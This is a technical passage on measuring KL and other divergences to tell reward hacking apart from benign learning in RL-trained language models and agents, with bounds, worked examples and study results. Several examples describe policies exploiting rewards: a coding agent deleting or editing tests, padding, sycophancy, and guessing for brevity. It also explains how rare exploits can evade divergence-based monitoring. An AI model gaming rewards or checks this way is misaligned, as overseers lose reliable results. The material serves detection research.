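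The sub-Gaussian limit is a useful check when applied to the proxy reward. Suppose the average proxy reward has risen by 3 standard deviations and the measured divergence is 1 nat. If the reward were normally distributed, the rise could not exceed 1.41 standard deviations. Either the measured divergence is wrong or extreme rewards are more common than under a normal distribution.

### What an average can hide

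A 1% exploit rate barely changes the average quality of a policy's responses, but a service that gives a million responses a day would produce 10,000 exploits a day. That may be tolerable if the exploit is padding, but much less so if it is a coding agent deleting tests it cannot pass.

The divergence in the training objective is also an average over prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in 1,000, the trained policy exploits the reward every time, while the reference policy does so once in a million responses. Suppose also that the trained policy matches the reference policy on all other prompts. The divergence is then 13.8 nats on the affected prompts but only 0.014 nats overall, and a test set of 256 prompts has a 77% chance of containing none of the affected ones. Even when the overall divergence is low, it is therefore worth listing the prompts where it is largest and reading responses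 to them.

Low divergence is no reassurance if the reference policy already hacks. If it pads 30% of its answers, raising that rate to 60% takes as little as 0.19 nats, because making an already common response more common adds little divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy's true reward as the threshold for hacking, so their definition misses an exploit that the trained policy inherited unchanged. The reference policy can already hack if it has been through an earlier round of reinforcement learning or learned from another model's outputs. The remedy is to inspect its responses for exploits before using it as a baseline.

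### When extreme rewards are common

The limits on average reward assume that extreme rewards are very rare under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that without this assumption there may be no limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

The proxy reward is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$, the probability that a response from the reference policy earns a proxy reward above $t$, eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. The proof assumes that the average proxy reward under the reference policy is zero, and constructs a policy as follows.

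1. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a target gain $c$.
2. Raise the total probability of responses above the threshold from $\bar F(t)$ to $c/t$. Multiply the probabilities of all these responses by the same factor, and scale down all the others by another.
3. Each response above the threshold earns more than $t$, so together they contribute more than $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the average. As $t$ grows, the contribution of the other responses approaches zero.
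4. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log\big(1/\bar F(t)\big)$.
5. Because the reward is heavy-tailed, $\log\big(1/\bar F(t)\big)$ is eventually less than $at$, which makes the divergence less than $ac$. Since $a$ can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at $c$ or above.

Since the target $c$ was arbitrary, a policy can have as large a proxy reward and as small a divergence as we like. The construction works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and, for any distribution over texts, some policy produces it. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, a policy with near-zero divergence has nearly the same average true reward as the reference policy, however large its proxy reward.

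To see how fast this happens, suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds any value $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$, and the trained policy's reward exceeds the threshold $t$ with probability $1/t^{0.8}$.

| Threshold | Trained policy's rate above it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.057 | 16,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.00047 | 250 million |
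| 1 billion | 0.0000063% | 95 | 0.0000028 | 4 trillion |

From top to bottom, the proxy reward rises as the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, but the chi-squared divergence grows because it squares the huge increase in the probability of the extreme responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that limiting Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$, restores a finite limit on reward for a wide class of heavy-tailed rewards.

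Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. They think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find a policy with high reward and almost no divergence. Rewards with a maximum, such as the share of unit tests passed, are not heavy-tailed, so the theorem does not apply to them. Clipping the reward also prevents the problem, but it can misspecify the reward if very large rewards are sometimes deserved.

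They did produce the basic pattern in training by adding an artificial error to the reward. They used one reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often a response contained the word "the". They then trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

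The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* presents the same theorem and warns that such a policy behaves exactly like the reference policy nearly all the time, so watching its outputs may reveal nothing. A commenter replied that training can only reinforce a response that came up during training, and that a reward large enough to matter despite its rarity would be an obvious outlier. The post's author called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". Logging the highest rewards in each batch along with the average takes little effort and could reveal such outliers.

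### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors in them are also light-tailed.

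Because sampling rarely finds extreme scores, the experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of responses and otherwise matched Llama 2-chat would have a divergence of $0.01\times(1339.70+\ln 0.01)$, or 13.35 nats. A policy that kept only the top one in 630,000 of Llama 2-chat's ordinary responses would have the same divergence.

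The paper gives the resulting gain in average reward as 0.02571, but the expression printed beside it, $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, equals 0.0190. The printed result would be right if the base reward were −0.3329, so a minus sign may be missing. Either way, the gain is tiny for such a large divergence.

Gibberish that a reward model wrongly scores highly is so improbable under the reference policy that using it in even 1% of responses noticeably raises the KL divergence. A fluent exploit that the reference policy would produce once in a million responses has a log-probability of only about −14, and using it in 1% of responses produces the divergence of 0.082 nats calculated earlier.

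More recent measurements also show mostly light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) scored a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics problems with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. In all nine additional cases it examined, a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well, although the rest of the distribution was irregular. But the top 20% is much less extreme than the one-in-a-million responses that matter here.

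In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the highest-scoring responses are still good. They studied best-of-n selection on 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 responses per prompt. Failures among the top-scoring responses were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, one reward model failed when it was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256. When the model was also given the questions, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline.

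Gui and colleagues also prove that a flaw affecting only the top fraction $\delta$ of responses has almost no effect on best-of-n until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. A flaw in the top one in a million responses would go undetected with 256 samples, and probably with 16,000. Reinforcement learning can still find it, because training makes high-scoring responses more common and then samples again from the changed policy.

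Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee that optimization improves the true reward also requires the errors to be independent of response quality, and they say this independence seems to fail in practice. They think this is why earlier experiments found that true reward fell under heavy optimization even though reward models look light-tailed. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can do worse than picking a response at random when errors are normally distributed but largest for bad responses.

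### A guarantee that the true reward has risen

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a result that connects the proxy reward to the true one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, $g$ the policy's gain in average proxy reward, and $\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}$ the standard deviation of true reward under the reference policy. Measure $g$ in standard deviations of the proxy reward. Then

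$$\frac{J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi)-J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, this is the same as the chi-squared divergence between their responses.

With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the right-hand side is $(1-0.8)/0.6$, so the true reward must have risen by at least a third of a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4 instead, the right-hand side is $(1-1.6)/0.6=-1$. The theorem then no longer guarantees an improvement, but it doesn't show hacking either. Splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it gives a sharper range, in which the true reward could have fallen by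 as much as 0.79 standard deviations or risen by as much as 1.99.

The guarantee covers a narrow range of cases. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that $g$ can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a proxy gain of 1 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 1. At that gain, the theorem stops guaranteeing improvement once the chi-squared divergence reaches 1.56. Because the KL divergence is never larger than $\log(1+\chi^2)$, a policy within this range has a KL divergence of at most 0.94 nats per response. At 10 nats, the chi-squared divergence is at least 22,000, and the proxy reward would have to rise by about 119 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed improvement.

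Using the theorem also requires knowing the correlation, which depends on the unobserved true reward. One would estimate the correlation from human ratings or a gold reward on the reference policy's responses. The theorem is therefore most useful for certifying a lightly trained policy whose responses people have already rated.

### Small changes over a long episode

An agent that acts many times in the same environment can end up in very different situations after small changes in its action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show this outside language models, in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes where the policy gives insulin to keep blood glucose healthy. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. In one example, the trained policy's typical doses are only slightly lower than the reference policy's. Glucose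 carries over from one step to the next, so the effect of the lower doses accumulates, and the patient's typical levels end up far outside the healthy range.

The choice of penalty made a large difference. These are median true rewards over five random seeds, where values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained with no penalty | −599.0 |
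| Best KL penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| Best chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on action probabilities prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference policy, while the penalty on occupancy measures achieved most of the possible improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for almost any penalty on average action divergence, there is an environment in which a policy can improve the penalized objective while lowering the true reward.

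In a simplified example, an agent takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the reference policy has a 0.01% chance of making a mistake it cannot undo, such as overwriting the only copy of a file. Training raises that chance to 0.2% and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Reference policy | Trained policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the mistake in one step | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Chance of the mistake in an episode | 9.5% | 86% | 1.77 |
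| Share of steps spent after the mistake | 5% | 57% | at least 1.06 |

The divergence is only 0.004 nats at a single step, but it adds up to 1.77 nats over all the steps before the mistake. As Kwa and colleagues note, the divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each action, so the exploit-rate bound still holds for agents if $p$, $q$ and the divergence all refer to complete episodes. Averaging the divergence per step or per token can hide the change.

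The last row uses an occupancy measure to compare how often the policies are in the damaged state. For a model writing one response, this comparison adds nothing to KL divergence computed over every token. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the action and occupancy versions of the divergence are equal in this case, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. This condition doesn't hold for an agent that uses tools or talks to people over several turns, since its surroundings can respond unpredictably and different actions can lead to the same state.

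Occupancy divergence is harder to measure because nobody can read the probability of a state directly from the model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and converted its output into an estimate of the log-ratio. The estimate was accurate in the glucose simulator, where they could check it against the correct value. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be comparing the files and test results that the two policies leave behind. Kwa and colleagues caution that KL divergence remains vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards even when it compares occupancy measures.

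## Harmless reasons for a large divergence

Suppose training teaches a chatbot to open every answer with a friendly phrase that the reference policy used 5% of the time. If the chatbot then continues exactly as the reference policy would after that phrase, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats per response. That is about 36 times the 0.082 nats needed to raise a one-in-a-million exploit to 1% of responses. Anyone who investigated only the training runs with the highest divergence would therefore pick the run with the friendly phrase and miss the one with the exploit.

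The greeting is a benign deviation, a departure from the reference policy that does not come from exploiting a flaw in the reward. Several other benign deviations produce large divergences, even when measured correctly.

### A skill the reward was meant to teach

If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained policy always solves it, the divergence on that problem is at least $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. An exploit that went from one in 1,000 attempts to every attempt would produce the same minimum divergence. The RLHF Book's slides show a training run of the open model OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward from an automatic answer checker climbs while the divergence rises and then fluctuates, and the slides describe this shape as healthy.

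A new skill should produce most of its divergence on prompts that the reference policy usually failed. Evaluators can check this by sorting held-out prompts by the reference policy's success rate and comparing the divergence across them. High divergence on prompts the reference policy already solved needs another explanation. High divergence on hard prompts could come from either a new skill or reward hacking, because a coding agent has the most reason to delete tests when it cannot pass them. Someone therefore still has to confirm that the new answers are right.

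*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines this kind of learning token by token. The main experiments compare Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability, and the other with SimpleRL, a more constrained GRPO recipe. The team sampled 32 responses to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every position.

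On AIME 2024, more than 83% of positions had near-zero divergence under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B showed similar patterns. Divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Even at the positions that changed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model.

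Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced many more positions with high divergence, spread along the whole response. Some of that spread may come from DeepSeek-R1's style. The contrast is another reason to measure a chatbot's divergence from the instruction-tuned model rather than from the base model.

The team then swapped tokens to test which changes mattered. The base model wrote the response, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a small threshold. The team also did the reverse, with the trained model writing and the base model choosing at those positions. The table shows how many tokens had to change to bring accuracy roughly to the other model's level, not counting swaps where both models picked the same token.

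| Test | Method | Tokens inserted | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base into trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
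| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base into trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained into base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base into trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew. When DAPO's tokens were instead inserted at random positions on AIME 2024, accuracy improved only slowly, so the choice of positions mattered. Many of the substituted tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but they changed the course of the rest of the solution.

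These experiments concern training on checkable answers, and training on human preferences may spread its changes across tokens differently. Swapping tokens shows which changes raise the score, but not whether the policy gets that score by doing the task as intended. If a grader had a loophole, inserting the few tokens that begin the exploit would raise the score in the same way.

### A new format or tone

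A change of format can produce a large divergence in very few tokens, because the reference policy would often continue in much the same way after the new opening. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the base model ranked each chosen token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three, and many of these were stylistic words such as "However" and "Here" or words used in refusals, such as "cannot". The KL divergence was highest at the start of the response and declined as it went on.

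*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that the shifted tokens were mainly stylistic. However, Lin and colleagues started their comparison from base models, so it includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as any RLHF. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that changes in reasoning ability may be less superficial than these findings suggest.

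Leaving a new opening's tokens out of the sum separates its effect from the rest of the divergence. The divergence at each later token is computed given the preceding text, including the opening, so in the greeting example the remainder is zero. If most of the divergence remains, the opening does not explain it.

A style change stops being harmless when the policy learns the style because it is rewarded more than its value to users justifies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for this by comparing how strongly reward models and people favour responses with a given feature. If the reward model's preference is much stronger, the model may have amplified a minor pattern in its training data.

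OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar check on the goblin habit. The Nerdy reward tended to favour outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. They had about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses. During training, however, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

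OpenAI saw the use of "goblin" rise by 175% after one model launch. KL divergence would have been a poor way to detect this change. If the word had initially appeared in one response in 1,000, the rise could have added as little as 0.001 nats to the divergence.

### Longer or shorter answers

Making answers longer adds little divergence by itself. Suppose the reference policy stops after each sentence with probability 0.2, and training lowers this to 0.1 but changes nothing else. The average answer doubles from 5 sentences to 10, but the divergence is only 0.37 nats. Longer answers produce large readings mainly because other small changes add up over more tokens.

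Some of the extra length can come from the training algorithm instead of the reward. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, scores them against each other, and divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. If a wrong answer has a relative score of −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

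Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this division by length may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, which many people had read as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO, an older algorithm common in RLHF.

The effect varies in size. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) compared a GRPO model with an earlier checkpoint from step 100. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, while incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where correct and incorrect samples roughly balance, but stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports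 a large gap between correct and incorrect lengths when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's averaging.

The check is to track the lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately, on the same prompts. If only the incorrect responses grow, the loss is a likely cause. The same prompts are needed because hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes.

Added length is no longer harmless when words that add nothing raise the reward. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer responses accounted for much of the rise in reward in three RLHF settings, and traced the problem mainly to the reward models. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvements over supervised fine-tuning, which also casts doubt on how those improvements were measured. Changing the reward can show whether a particular run rewarded length.

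### Probability concentrated on answers the reference policy already favoured

The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reward slightly favours familiar text, responses that were already likely become even more likely.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model such a reward as the true reward plus $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, ignoring noise. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

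$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When several answers have equal true reward, the last factor cancels and training only sharpens the reference policy. The researchers tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model supplying the probabilities and 0.65 with another, so raters did prefer the more typical response. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that outputs can instead be too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

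Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha=\beta$. The optimal policy squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which gives a divergence of 0.09 nats. The divergence can be much larger for long text. If a policy always gives the same 200-token answer, and each token has a reference probability of 0.7, the divergence is 71 nats even though every token was a likely choice.

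Splitting the divergence into two averages makes this pattern visible:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The first average measures how improbable the trained policy's responses are under the reference policy. The second is the trained policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. The two are equal when the policies are identical. In the three-answer example, sharpening lowers the first average from 0.90 to 0.69 and the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59. A new exploit usually raises the first average, because the reference policy rarely produced such responses. Longer text also raises it, so the comparison works best between responses of similar length. The comparison cannot rule out an exploit that the reference policy already produced often, such as padding.

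Concentrating probability on a few responses is harmless if users need only one good answer. A story generator that tells everyone the same story is less useful, but this loss can't be detected by scoring each response separately. The change becomes reward hacking when familiar wording earns more reward than better but less typical content, and the policy learns to prefer the familiar wording.

### Drift unrelated to reward

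Each training update relies on a limited sample of responses, so it also changes probabilities in ways unrelated to reward. Without a KL penalty, little reverses these changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they can increase the divergence without raising either the proxy reward or the gold reward. In their experiments, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps without a KL penalty, and reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for comparable optimization. They therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods.

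Random rewards help test whether a policy can diverge without reward hacking, because no response can earn more of them on average than another. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They also found that training Qwen2.5-Math models on spurious rewards raised the share of responses that reason in code, without running it, from 65% to over 90%. That change alone requires a KL divergence of at least 0.17 nats from the original model. Other model families often gained nothing from rewards that helped Qwen.

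Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so common habits can gain more probability in each update. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings about this explanation, so it remains uncertain.

A divergence that keeps rising after the proxy reward has levelled off is one sign of drift. Repeating the run with another random seed helps identify accidental changes, which are unlikely to recur, but the growth of code reasoning might well recur because it has a systematic cause. A control run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings can reveal both kinds of change, although a policy trained on a real reward may drift by a different amount.

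### Breaking a divergence down

As an invented example, take a chatbot that diverges from its reference policy by 6 nats per response.

1. **Record the divergence at every token.** For each sampled response, keep the Rao–Blackwellized estimator's value at every position, not only the total. Store each one with its prompt group, position and chosen token, along with the response's length.

2. **Split by prompt group.** Multiply each group's divergence by its share of prompts.

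| Prompt group | Share of prompts | KL per response (nats) | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 70% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Coding | 20% | 14 | 2.8 |
| Safety | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |

A large divergence may reflect a change that training was supposed to make. After the safety training in *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, divergence was high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones, as intended. If training was not meant to change coding here, the 14-nat divergence on coding needs explaining.

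3. **Split by token position.** Count positions from both the start and the end, since openings and stopping decisions otherwise blur together when lengths vary. Suppose 3 of the 4 nats on chat prompts fall within the first ten tokens, where the new greeting appears. That leaves 1 nat to explain.

4. **Separate length from divergence per token.** Let $L$ be the mean length and $k$ the pooled divergence per token, so that the divergence per response is $Lk$. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

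$$\Delta(Lk)=\bar{k}\,\Delta L+\bar{L}\,\Delta k,$$

   where the bars denote averages of the two checkpoints' values. If coding responses went from 200 tokens at 0.02 nats to 400 tokens at 0.035, the divergence rose by 10 nats. Length accounts for 5.5 of them and the higher rate per token for 4.5.

5. **Split by type of change.** Label responses by visible features, such as the greeting, a bulleted list or a new way of handling tests. The KL divergence between the two policies' label frequencies is the part that the labels explain, and the average divergence within each label is the remainder. Combine overlapping features into joint labels, because adding their separate contributions can count the same change twice. Within the remainder, sort high-divergence tokens by their reference probability. A choice among the reference policy's top three suggests re-ranking, while one it gave less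 than 1% is more unusual and deserves attention first.

6. **Read whole responses.** High-divergence tokens show where the policy chose a different path, but the harm may come later. A coding agent might diverge sharply at the words "edit the test file" and hardly at all while making the edit, because the reference policy would have continued the same way from there.

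## How well divergence separates hacking from ordinary learning

Two papers test fairly directly how often a large divergence coincides with hacking. The older one compares finished policies in simulators, and the newer one compares rewards for training language models.

### Policies in traffic and epidemic simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards. In four cases, behaviour changed abruptly beyond some model size, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose. These changes were hard to predict from smaller models, so the researchers built a benchmark, Polynomaly, for catching bad policies without access to the true reward, though none of its policies is a language model.

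A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible. It then scores 10 to 23 other policies per task. One of the researchers had labelled these acceptable or problematic by their true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. The scoring works as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy 5 times in a traffic simulator or 32 times in the epidemic simulator.
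2. At regular intervals, take the situation the unknown policy has reached and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action there.
3. Measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, $\tfrac12\sum_a\big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2$, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Turn these distances into one score by taking their mean or their range.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and one that scores policies at random averages 50%.

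| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
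| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The results range from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The samples are very small. The first task has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so 81.0% and 76.2% differ by one pair.

Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. They choose the threshold that gives the best score on the labelled policies. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, but flagging every policy gives the same score, because seven out of ten are problematic.

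The poor results probably have several causes. Averaging can hide a brief but important difference. In the epidemic simulator, the policy adjusts restrictions daily, and a larger model learned to raise them earlier than a smaller one. If a policy differs completely from the trusted one on 5 of 200 days and matches it on the rest, the mean Hellinger distance is 0.025, while the range is 1, the maximum. But the range can be high for an acceptable policy that acts unusually just once. Both scores can also be high for a policy that is better than the trusted one, because it has to act differently to do better.

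Comparing actions also misses small changes that add up to a very different situation, as in the glucose example. Laidlaw and colleagues later tested penalties in Pan's simulators. In the epidemic simulator, the best KL penalty on actions gave a median true reward of −12.20, hardly better than the reference policy's −12.26. A KL penalty on the states visited gave −10.24. In the traffic simulator, both kinds of penalty did clearly better than the reference policy. These experiments tested ways to prevent hacking, so they support this explanation of the detectors' failures only indirectly.

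Much of the later work on detection uses other signals. Wang and colleagues argue that KL divergence treats all deviations alike, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little increase in divergence. One alternative is to look for outliers in the reward model's internal representation of responses, as in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). Another is to have a language model read the transcripts. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges in *RH-Detect* and found AUROCs from 81.7% to 96.2%. Those figures are for single transcripts, so they are not directly comparable with Polynomaly's.

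### Rewards compared by the drift they cause

Li and colleagues use divergence to decide which of several rewards to trust. They pair a main reward for correctness with one of four auxiliary rewards. In mathematics, one favours answers under 200 tokens and another favours negative final answers. In programming, one favours programs that finish within 60 milliseconds and another favours programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, which is too fast for any correct program in the test set.

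Adding a brevity reward to a correctness reward can greatly reduce accuracy. Qwen3-4B, trained on correctness alone, solved 63.4% of problems in at least one of four attempts (a pass@4 of 0.634). With an equally weighted brevity reward added, pass@4 was 0.220, and the average response shrank from 310 tokens to 9, which leaves room for little more than a guess. When only correct answers could earn the brevity reward, pass@4 was 0.581 and responses averaged 175 tokens.

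The starting model, which is the reference policy, scored only 0.076 on correctness, apparently in part because its answers averaged 497 tokens and the limit was 512. The guessing policy scores higher, so it would not be hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. But it has clearly given up correctness for brevity compared with the policy trained on correctness alone.

A KL penalty did not separate the exploit from useful learning either. With a coefficient of 0.01, accuracy on single attempts was 0.203, about the same as the 0.207 without a penalty. With a coefficient of 1, the policy stopped giving short guesses but learned almost nothing, reaching an accuracy of 0.054 compared with 0.049 for the starting model. Training on correctness alone reached 0.503. A coefficient between 0.01 and 1 might work better.

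Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps. They then measure each copy's reverse KL per token on 256 held-out prompts and trust the reward that caused the least drift. The last column gives the corresponding ratio for forward KL.

| Model | Auxiliary reward | Reverse KL, auxiliary | Reverse KL, correctness | Reverse ratio | Forward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
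| Qwen3-1.7B | Short answer | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Program under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Program under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short answer | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Program under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
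| Qwen3-4B | Program under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

Reverse KL was lower for the correctness reward than for the auxiliary rewards in every comparison. In mathematics, the auxiliary rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as the correctness reward. Forward KL is less reliable, and for short answers on Qwen3-4B it was higher for the correctness reward.

### Whether response length drives the ranking

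Dividing by length favours the policy with longer responses, and some of the exploits are extremely short. Li and colleagues report average lengths for the fully trained policies but not for the 300-step copies. If the copies had similar lengths, the brevity results on Qwen3-4B would be:

| Training reward | KL per token | Tokens | KL per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 4.18 | 9 | about 38 nats |
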